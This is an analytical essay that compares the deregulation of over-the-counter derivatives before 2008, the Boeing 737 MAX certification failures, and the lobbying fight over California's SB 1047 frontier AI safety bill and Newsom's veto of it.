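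Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, saw a related weakness in the Treasury's case and wrote in an internal email that, by this argument, "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market." Summers, answering the Senate, said the CFTC had reviewed many of its other rules without upsetting anyone. By then, Born had agreed not to propose new rules on swaps until Congress returned the following year.

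The officials also feared that business would move abroad. Summers said this had already begun, but his evidence came mostly from the dealers and their customers. He cited an unnamed software company that was "said to have decided" to work in Britain. The dealers' trade association had also claimed that, in an earlier episode, legal doubts drove large parts of the swap business offshore. In both cases the officials were relying on firms that wanted to stay unregulated.

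Finally, Summers argued that the parties were mostly sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves from fraud and from each other's insolvency, and that banking and securities laws already covered most of them. He saw no clear evidence of a need for more regulation and said its supporters "must bear the burden of demonstrating that need." Born was trying to collect such evidence. In 1925, Robert Kehoe had placed the same burden on supporters of regulating leaded gasoline.

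### Long-Term Capital Management and the freeze

A test came within two months, when Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse in September 1998. It was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions, and it had made very large bets with borrowed money and derivatives. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organized a $3.6 billion rescue, which the fund's own dealers paid for.

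Those dealers were the kind of sophisticated party Summers had described, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the main ones had not known the size of the fund's positions. Greenspan told Congress that a default could have caused large losses even for market participants who had no dealings with the fund. An expert trader may be able to protect itself, but it has little reason to protect others who would be harmed if it failed.

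In October 1998 Congress nevertheless limited the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps until March 30, 1999. It said it wanted to give the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, time to study the subject. The promise of another study counts in the officials' favor, but three of the group's four members had opposed the CFTC's inquiry from the start.

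The group reported on the hedge fund first, in April 1999. While the staff were drafting that report, Douglas Elmendorf, a White House economist, suggested emphasizing that financial innovation had outgrown the existing rules. He admitted in a memo that he wasn't sure how much of what had happened this explained, but called it "a convenient argument because it absolves us of regulating badly in the past." The memo shows that one adviser was concerned about appearances, but it does not prove that his superiors disbelieved what they published.

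### The 2000 Act

Born left office in June 1999. In November the President's Working Group on Financial Markets unanimously recommended, in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), that Congress exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties from the law that the CFTC enforces. Born's successor, William Rainer, signed the report. The group found "no compelling evidence of problems involving bilateral swap agreements" that would justify regulation under that law.

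The report qualified its call for deregulation. It would have kept contracts on farm products and other commodities in limited supply under the law, because traders can manipulate their prices more easily. It recommended that Congress permit supervised clearinghouses for swaps, which could stop one firm's failure from spreading, but it did not propose requiring their use. It also said that some regulation might become necessary later. *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives* (Williams 1999), a White House memo written two weeks earlier, had summarized the report's premise as the view that the market should grow without fear of legal uncertainty or "increased regulatory burdens."

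Congress followed this general approach in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which President Bill Clinton signed in December 2000. The Act ended nearly all CFTC and SEC oversight of over-the-counter derivatives. The SEC could still pursue fraud in contracts based on securities, and the CFTC kept weaker powers over exchanges.

The Act also overrode state laws on gambling and bucket shops, which took bets on the price of shares or grain without buying any for the customer. Many derivatives resemble such bets because neither side needs to own the thing whose price they depend on, so a state court might have declared them void. There is a fair case for having one national rule on whether a contract is valid, and in 1992 Congress had already given some protection to swaps that met the CFTC's conditions. The 2000 Act extended that protection but removed the federal regulator. Federal preemption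 can replace many state rules with one national rule, but Congress put almost nothing in place of the state rules it overrode here. Opponents of state AI laws also sought federal preemption in 2025 and 2026.

### AIG and the growth of the market

The credit default swap was the derivative that mattered most in 2008. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if a particular bond or loan defaults. This works like insurance, except that the buyer need not own the debt and no insurance regulator makes the seller set money aside. Shortly before the Act passed, New York's insurance department decided that a swap was not insurance if the buyer did not own the debt.

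Selling this protection can look like risk-free income for years. For example, a seller that charges 0.1% a year to cover $100 million of bonds earns $100,000 annually, but a complete default would cost it a thousand years of fees. Without a rule on reserves, the seller can treat the whole fee as profit until a default occurs.

AIG took on about half a trillion dollars of credit risk in this market without having to post initial collateral, because its partners trusted its excellent credit rating. When the housing market fell, AIG had $79 billion of exposure to mortgage products that were losing value, and taxpayers paid for a large bailout. AIG and the other big losers were sophisticated parties, but they misjudged their own risk. The Commission concluded that they had "believed their own models" and kept the parts of the risk that they considered safest.

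The notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide rose from $95.2 trillion at the end of 2000 to $672.6 trillion in June 2008, or about 30% a year. The market had also grown quickly before the Act, although people often attribute this sevenfold increase to the Act. An industry survey of the main contracts implies growth of about 45% a year from the end of 1994 to mid-1997, although the two measures cover different contracts. The figures used by the Working Group and the Commission imply growth of only about 9% a year from the end of 1998 to the end of 2000. Growth therefore sped up after the Act, but low interest rates and the housing boom could explain much of that.

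### The verdict of 2011 and the dissents

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the Act a "key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis." It blamed derivatives for fueling the trade in risky mortgages, because investors were more willing to hold these mortgages when they could buy protection against default. It also blamed derivatives for spreading losses when that protection failed. Born was one of the ten commissioners and supported the majority report, so she was partly judging a dispute she had taken part in.

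Four commissioners dissented. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas thought the majority had blamed too many things. According to the encyclopedia entry *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Hennessey and Holtz-Eakin called the majority's report an "account of bad events" rather than a focused explanation. They also pointed out that banks had failed in European countries with different regulators. Peter Wallison argued in a separate dissent that government housing policy caused the crisis by encouraging risky loans. He saw little evidence that credit default swaps had spread the crisis from firm to firm.

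Given the dissents, it is hard to claim that regulating derivatives would have prevented the crisis. Bad mortgages would still have lost money. But on either side's account of the housing bubble, AIG could not have built up such a position so cheaply if regulation had required it to hold collateral or reserves.

It is less certain that Born's inquiry would have led to such a requirement, because she had proposed no rule and credit default swaps were then a small part of the market. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011) also describes the AIG unit responsible as headquartered in London, where American rules might not have reached it. Still, American taxpayers paid for the rescue, so whether the business stayed in the United States had been a poor measure of the country's interest.

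### Ideology, lobbying or short-sightedness

Born later said that some officials resisted her because they opposed regulation as a matter of doctrine, and others because they wanted to keep the big banks happy. The evidence supports both explanations, though they apply to different officials.

Greenspan's beliefs about regulation best explain his position. He had opposed derivatives legislation well before Born's inquiry, and he considered it "unnecessary" to regulate private deals between professionals. In 1999 he declined to endorse even the Working Group's modest proposal for closer risk assessment of dealers' unregulated affiliates. He knew the market was untested but trusted its participants to manage the risk. After the crisis he told the Commission only that credit default swaps "did create problems."

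Rubin told the Commission that he had personally agreed with Born's views but that the financial industry's opposition was "insurmountable." The April notes partly support his account, because they record that he accepted the substance of her position. But they also record that he threatened to contradict her in public, which went well beyond declining to fight the banks for her. His statement is the clearest sign of industry influence in the case, and it suggests that officials gave way to opposition they expected as well as to actual lobbying.

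After leaving the Treasury, Rubin joined Citigroup, which had paid him more than $115 million by January 2009 and needed a $45 billion bailout. The job is a reason for suspicion, but the meeting notes and emails do not connect it to his position on derivatives, and colleagues with different careers shared that position.

Short-termism in the strict sense is harder to establish. The officials treated a loss of business in the coming months as urgent and a future market failure as something to study, even after Rosen warned that a pension plan might lose workers' savings in the meantime. But no surviving note or email shows anyone dismissing the danger because it would come after they had left office. Their belief that markets correct themselves and their reliance on the banks for information explain more of their conduct, and both led them to give the later risk too little weight.

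Clinton said in 2010 that his advisers had been wrong about derivatives and that he had been wrong to listen to them. Summers conceded that by 2008 the rules were "manifestly inadequate," but said the risks could not necessarily have been foreseen years earlier. He may be right about credit default swaps, but in 1998 he had opposed an inquiry into the risks.

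## The Boeing 737 MAX and safety certification delegated to the manufacturer

Unlike the derivatives market, the 737 MAX had a regulator with the power to stop it. No airline could carry passengers in the aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it as safe. But Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the FAA, under an arrangement that Congress had widened at the industry's request. Boeing also kept important facts about the flight-control software from the FAA and from pilots. This concealment was a separate problem from the delegation, but each made the other worse. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

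### Why the FAA relies on company engineers

The FAA appoints some of a manufacturer's employees to check that a design meets FAA safety rules. These authorized representatives stay on the company's payroll but are supposed to act for the agency. While Boeing was developing the MAX, FAA officials could choose which systems to review themselves and which to delegate, and they delegated most of the work. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* cites a 2013 government report showing that people outside the FAA carried out more than 90% of certification tasks.

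The FAA has good reasons to delegate certification work to manufacturers. Much of what needs approval on an airliner is routine, and in 2015 the head of Boeing's commercial airplane division complained to Congress about long waits for approval of seats and bathrooms. The people who understand a new system best usually work for the company that designed it, and the FAA struggles to hire and keep such engineers because private firms pay more. Air safety regulators in other countries delegate too.

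The safety record also counts in favor of delegation. In the 20 years before 2018, deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation fell by 95%, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. Many other things improved over those years, so the figure doesn't show that delegation made flying safer, but delegation was in use throughout and can hardly have been reckless in itself. Manufacturers have their own reasons to be careful, because an airliner crash, unlike the harm from leaded gasoline, is hard to miss, and investigators usually find out what went wrong.

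Delegating certification can make an agency depend on the people it inspects. Boeing employees did virtually all the analysis of the software involved in the crashes, and the two FAA employees who reviewed it were relatively unfamiliar with such systems. An independent task force concluded that the FAA would probably have looked harder at the dangerous features if it had known the technical details better. The Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis* (2019) describes FAA engineers searching their files after the first crash and realizing they did not fully understand the software. Delegation probably makes this dependence worse over time, since engineers who rarely do the analysis get little practice at spotting its flaws. Government testing of AI models raises the same difficulty.

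### How the industry won more delegation

Claims Journal (2019) reported that in 2012 Congress told the FAA to consider how to expand the use of company employees, over the objections of some people at the agency. The same year, an industry-dominated committee called for "full utilization of available delegation." A Boeing executive and Ali Bahrami, then an FAA official, ran the committee. Bahrami later became an industry lobbyist and then returned to the FAA as its head of aviation safety.

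The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019) traced how that phrase became law, using drafts of the bill and interviews with more than 50 people. From 2014, Boeing and its trade associations told Congress that FAA staff interpreted the rules arbitrarily and that faster certification would help American companies compete with foreign rivals. Boeing was in regular touch with the House aide who helped write the bill. Its lobbyists also worked with the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, whose state is home to Boeing's main factories. Her amendment, which automatically let manufacturers approve anything of low or medium risk, passed without debate. The aide who had dealt with the lobbyists became a Boeing lobbyist in 2019.

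The resulting FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 made the agency hand over almost all certification work at the start of a project. Officials could take back certification of a system only after finding a problem through an investigation or inspection. The Act also sent disputes and missed deadlines automatically to managers on both sides. A new committee, with 17 industry members and two from unions, would set goals for the agency.

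Brian Morris, an FAA safety official, had warned in 2015 that "Congress is asking us to wait till we find a hazard." The bill put the burden of proof on the regulator, much as the Kehoe rule had for leaded gasoline. A spokesman for the House transportation committee replied that members had considered this concern and disagreed, and that the FAA could set the terms of the investigation. The agency could not campaign against the bill because federal law forbids it from using public resources to lobby Congress.

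Most of this was open argument rather than obstruction. Boeing argued for the changes in public testimony as well as in private, and both parties supported them. Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who later led the House investigation of the crashes, praised the changes in 2018. The Act did not cause the crashes, because the FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017 under the earlier rules. But legislators can miss a few paragraphs in a 463-page bill. Bill Nelson, a former senator who co-sponsored the law, said afterwards that nobody had pointed the provisions out to him and that he would have tried to stop them.

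### MCAS and the simulator

Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with the new Airbus A320neo, so it fitted larger engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing can lose lift. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. But MCAS used only one of the two sensors, so a single fault could make it push the nose down in normal flight. When the pilots pulled the nose back up, MCAS could push it down again. They could stop it by cutting power to the stabilizer with two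 switches, if they worked out what was happening.

Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Its December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The program's chief project engineer told investigators that avoiding the requirement was a "design objective."

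This objective shaped what Boeing told regulators and pilots. In June 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact." An authorized representative, who was supposed to act for the FAA, agreed. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

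In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the situation "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said the rules didn't require it to share those documents.

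In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours. When colleagues asked about possible simulator training in March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot wrote, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." He later talked at least one airline out of using a simulator.

Boeing expected pilots to cope with an MCAS malfunction even though most of them had never heard of the system. The expectation had some basis, because one crew did cope. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and an extra pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. But the captain didn't record this in the maintenance log, and the next day's crew, who had no third pilot, crashed.

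The Southwest contract gave Boeing a large and immediate reason to play down MCAS, but the records don't show that its leaders knowingly traded lives for money. The chief project engineer said that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed ten seconds to respond. If that is true, Boeing had evidence that the man who approved the design had not seen. His seniority may explain little of why he hadn't, since he also said that he relied on engineers who did not formally report to him.

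### The FAA's estimate between the crashes

The Lion Air crash on October 29 killed all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft. The agency's next step was an internal estimate of the risk of further crashes, which FlightGlobal dates to December 3.

The FAA estimated that 15.4 fatal accidents would occur if nobody fixed MCAS, assuming a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of about 45 years, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). That is about one every three years, and the House investigators put the expected deaths at more than 2,900. DeFazio said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer. Neither the FAA nor Boeing made the result public, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked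 on new software.

In its defense, the FAA said it had never planned to leave the flaw in place. Its head, Steve Dickson, told Congress that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough in the meantime, Aerospace America reported. In the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'*, an FAA representative said that such analyses often overstate the danger.

The estimate works out at about one crash for every 312 aircraft over their working lives. Only a few hundred were in service that winter, so the chance of another crash in the few months before a fix was roughly 1%. Waiting could have seemed reasonable to an official who trusted the estimate and weighed that risk against the disruption of grounding every MAX.

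However, the first crash had come after only 17 months of service, with even fewer aircraft flying, and should have been very unlikely at the estimated rate. It was a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, although a single accident can be bad luck. Boeing also told the FAA that month that it had not reassessed possible failures of MCAS after the 2016 redesign. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method. The agency declined to discuss this estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

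On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure triggered MCAS, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. In December 2019 Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

### Delegation or concealment

The House committee investigated for 18 months and drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. It blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report for DeFazio, who had an interest in blaming others because he had supported the 2018 law, but much of the report rests on Boeing's own emails. Boeing and the FAA both maintained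 that the certification had followed the rules, which the committee took as proof that the rules were flawed.

Delegation best explains why nobody outside Boeing caught the danger of the MCAS redesign. PBS's *Did the FAA's deference to Boeing compromise safety of 737 Max* reports that by 2016 Boeing controlled the approval of MCAS, did not have to send the FAA a new safety assessment, and judged that the change made the system no more dangerous. An honest but mistaken company could have done the same, and the FAA would have been just as unaware.

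The authorized representatives should have been the safeguard. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and another raised similar concerns after a test flight in 2016. Colleagues discounted the second warning, and the representative did not take it to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure," and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

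Boeing concealed information from pilots and airlines. The clearest case is a warning light meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. On more than 80% of the fleet, the light did not work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the Lion Air crash. The manual it gave Lion Air described the light as if it worked. The FAA said that its safety rules did not require the light, but that Boeing had to install a working one once it was part of the approved design.

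Ending delegation would not have fixed this, because government inspectors also depend on the manufacturer for test results and descriptions of how a system works. Both problems affected the representatives who knew about the ten-second test and did not report it. Through delegation, the FAA had agents inside Boeing with access to the evidence, but they answered to Boeing's managers. In some cases their silence broke no rule, which suggests that requiring disclosure would have helped more than banning delegation.

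The FAA itself decided to keep the MAX flying after the October 2018 crash, though Boeing's silence had left the agency with poorer information.

### The 2020 law and the end of the criminal case

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, enacted on December 27, 2020, which still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers but adds safeguards. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how any system that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command might fail. The FAA approves each company representative who does certification work on its behalf, and the manufacturer's managers may not interfere with that work. Before delegating decisions on critical new design features, the agency must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

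The FAA has made some use of the protection for representatives. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations, including interfering with the independence of safety officials. Some of the violations were tied to an accident in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. After the accident, DeFazio, who had left Congress, said the government still hadn't solved its Boeing problem.

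The Justice Department charged Boeing over the concealment in 2021, alleging a conspiracy to defraud the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. The panel blew out two days before that agreement was due to expire. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, and in May 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea.

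Instead of facing trial, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, provide $444.5 million for the victims' families and spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programs, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Prosecutors argued that a trial might end in acquittal and leave Boeing with no further punishment. They had some reason to worry, since a jury had acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 families supported the deal.

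O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public." He held that he had no authority to block the deal merely because he disagreed about the public interest. An appeals court upheld his ruling on March 31, 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026), so the case ended without a conviction. The new fine was about the size of the discount Boeing would have owed Southwest if the FAA had required simulator training, and far less than Boeing lost from the grounding of the aircraft.

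## California's frontier AI bills and the campaign against SB 1047

In 2024, no American agency certified AI models. The companies building the most capable ones, known as frontier models, had promised the White House that they would test them for safety, but no law required them to. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 to make the testing compulsory. Both houses passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He signed a narrower law exactly a year later.

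The fight over SB 1047 is unusually well documented. Opponents made specific claims about the bill, Wiener answered them in writing, and one of the most active opponents replied point by point. The bill's text was public, so anyone can compare the claims with the bill as it stood at the time.

### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered companies that further trained, or fine-tuned, such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

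Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan that included tests for "critical harm." The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks, or from crimes that a model carried out with little human oversight. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm.

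SB 1047 would have required developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year from 2026 and to report any safety incident to the state attorney general within 72 hours. It would also have barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers to the state, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the first penalty would be at most $10 million, which is small compared with a $500 million disaster. But the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

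### How amendments changed it

Early versions of SB 1047 let developers exempt a model by certifying, before training it, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), their analysis for a June hearing. The Chamber, an opponent of the bill, had openly pointed out a real flaw, and the committee fixed it by removing the exemption, which made the bill stricter.

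The amendments of August 15 mostly favored the industry. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains them. They removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, moving its most important duties to an existing agency. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, a familiar standard from negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against it. In exchange for dropping the division, the amendments gave the public access to safety plans and audit reports, with some redactions.

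In the most important change, the final bill allowed civil penalties only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. Earlier versions had let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before anyone was hurt. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that the AI developer Anthropic asked for this change, and that it greatly reduced the protection the bill offered. The penalties therefore had the same weakness as ordinary liability law when accidents are rare and very large.

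### Who supported and opposed the bill

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed it. The trade associations, the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opposed it. a16z ran a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives.

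AI developers were split. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover, supported it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, including some from companies that opposed it.

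Some of the opposition came from politicians rather than companies. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable ones. She also feared that it would discourage companies from releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Several other California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

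Andreessen Horowitz had an obvious stake and disclosed it. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated August 2, the firm said it managed investments in nearly 100 AI development companies. The case for calling its campaign obstruction therefore depends mainly on whether its claims were true.

### Jail for developers

Y Combinator organized a letter from startups warning that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software," according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The claim had some basis, because in mid-2024 the bill required developers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with it. This would expand the scope of the crime of perjury, according to the official summary on Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* page.

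But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that neither a good-faith mistake nor a wrong prediction about a model would qualify. Y Combinator's claim was false because a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would have committed no crime.

Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury but made a better argument against using it in SB 1047. Executives would have had to swear to the size of harms that nobody can estimate well, and some would have feared prosecution for leaving out an unlikely disaster. Their lawyers would have told them to list every conceivable risk, and the state would have learned very little from the certificates. This is a sensible objection to attaching criminal penalties to forecasts, although a prosecutor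 would have had to prove that the executive lied.

Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August. Brookings doubted that the change mattered much, since prosecutors rarely charge perjury and find it hard to prove.

Critics also claimed that developers would have to prove their models could never cause a catastrophe. Lovely's *Lies and deception* attributes one version of this claim to Andreessen Horowitz, and a group of Caltech researchers made a similar objection. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance," which it defined as short of "full certainty or practical certainty." Andreessen Horowitz quoted that definition in its August letter while complaining that it was vague, so the firm knew by then, if not earlier, that the bill did not demand proof.

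### Startups

Wiener said that the bill did not cover startups, because it imposed obligations only on companies that spent more than $100 million training a model. This was a slight overstatement, since some AI startups raise very large sums, and one that spent that much on a single model would have been covered. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many startups had raised well over $100 million, but money raised from investors also pays for staff, failed experiments and smaller models.

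The firm was right that, when it wrote, the rule for fine-tuned models had a computing threshold but no dollar threshold. Brookings counts this statement among the misrepresentations, which seems a little unfair. Still, the practical effect was small. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, and the company would have had to spend that much on further training of an already covered model before the rule applied. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum.

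Andreessen Horowitz claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to SB 1047. The bill did apply to modified copies, but it placed the duties on the "developer," and a company became a developer only by training a covered model or fine-tuning one above the bill's threshold. A startup that adapted someone else's model would usually have had no duties.

The firm also warned that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold and that many more soon would. But it was counting all the computing used to train those models from scratch, and the threshold for that was more than three times higher. Its comparison with export controls from the 1990s, which it said would now cover an ordinary smartphone, is also flawed. As computing became cheaper, a model of a given size would eventually have fallen outside the bill's main definition, because training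 it would have cost less than $100 million.

### Open-source models and the "kill switch"

Opponents' strongest argument was about the bill's shutdown requirement. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers but not copies that other people have downloaded. If the bill had required developers to be able to shut down every copy, no company could have legally released a large open-source model.

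In June, the committee tried to limit SB 1047's shutdown requirement to models that a developer controls. Its amendment applied the requirement to modified or unmodified copies "controlled by a developer," but also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener wrote in July that the amendment made the exclusion of open-source models "crystal clear," and the committee's staff said the open-source community could "rest easy." Andreessen Horowitz replied that, read literally, the requirement still applied to covered models outside the developer's control.

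The firm was right about the wording but misjudged the drafters' intent, and the final bill added the missing words. Brookings, though otherwise critical of the opponents, also calls this claim ambiguous rather than false.

Fixing the shutdown rule did not remove the bill's burden on open-source developers. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and users can remove the safeguards from an open-source model. Brookings cites a case in which this took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. A developer planning to release a dangerous model openly would therefore have had a harder time meeting the standard than one that kept its model on its own servers. Wiener's claim that SB 1047 did "nothing to stifle" open source was too strong. He could have defended the burden instead, since nobody can recall an openly released model.

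### Leaving California

Y Combinator also predicted that companies would leave California because companies elsewhere would not face the same burden. Wiener answered that moving would not help, since the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He compared the bill to the state's data privacy law.

Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text contained no such rule, and the final bill's definition of a developer still does not mention doing business in California. Courts generally presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders. They might well have accepted Wiener's reading for a company selling its model to Californians, but he presented it as more certain than it was. The firm's own arguments were hard to reconcile, because it claimed both that developers could escape the bill by moving and that the bill unconstitutionally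 burdened business in other states.

Neither side had good evidence on whether SB 1047 would have driven companies out of California. Andreessen Horowitz cited a report that ranked California ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and gave examples of companies that had moved their headquarters or expanded elsewhere, but neither the ranking nor the examples isolate the effect of regulation. Wiener replied that people had made the same prediction about earlier California laws and that it "never works out that way," but no one could show that the prediction had always been wrong.

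### What the polls measured

Each side had a poll in which more respondents agreed with it than disagreed. The California Chamber of Commerce found 46% opposed to SB 1047 and 28% in favor. In late August, the AI Policy Institute, a group that supports regulation, found 70% in favor and 13% opposed.

The Chamber told people that the bill would create a new agency to decide how companies could develop AI, that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for failing to carry out bureaucrats' orders, and that some thought the bill would drive jobs out of the state. The AI Policy Institute said the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken proper precautions.

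The Chamber's question was worse because it included a false claim about small startups. The other poll's description was roughly accurate but mentioned no costs or objections. Most respondents had probably never read about the bill, so both polls mainly show how people react to a short description of it. The polls give some reason to think Californians liked the idea of safety testing, but not that they had weighed the bill's benefits against its costs.

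### The veto

The Senate passed an early version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Senate approved the final version in August by 30 to 9, and the Assembly vote was 48 to 16. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the bill had become milder in several ways.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security." He also criticized the bill for not considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation to rest on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

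Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He did not repeat the claims about jail, startups or companies leaving.

Newsom's argument about size has some merit. The state agency could have changed the bill's computing threshold, but its main definition would still have excluded any model that cost less than $100 million to train, however dangerous it was. But a gap in coverage is normally a reason to extend a law, and the veto left the largest models uncovered as well. The law that Newsom signed a year later used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and placed most of its duties on large companies, so size can hardly have been his only objection.

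It is unclear whether lobbying caused Newsom's veto. CalChamber (2024) thanked him for it, while the advocacy group Accountable Tech called it "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), but neither reaction shows why he did it. Earlier in September he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers, so he had heard at least one of the opponents' arguments. He could also have heard it from Lofgren or from academics, and listening to arguments is part of a politician's job.

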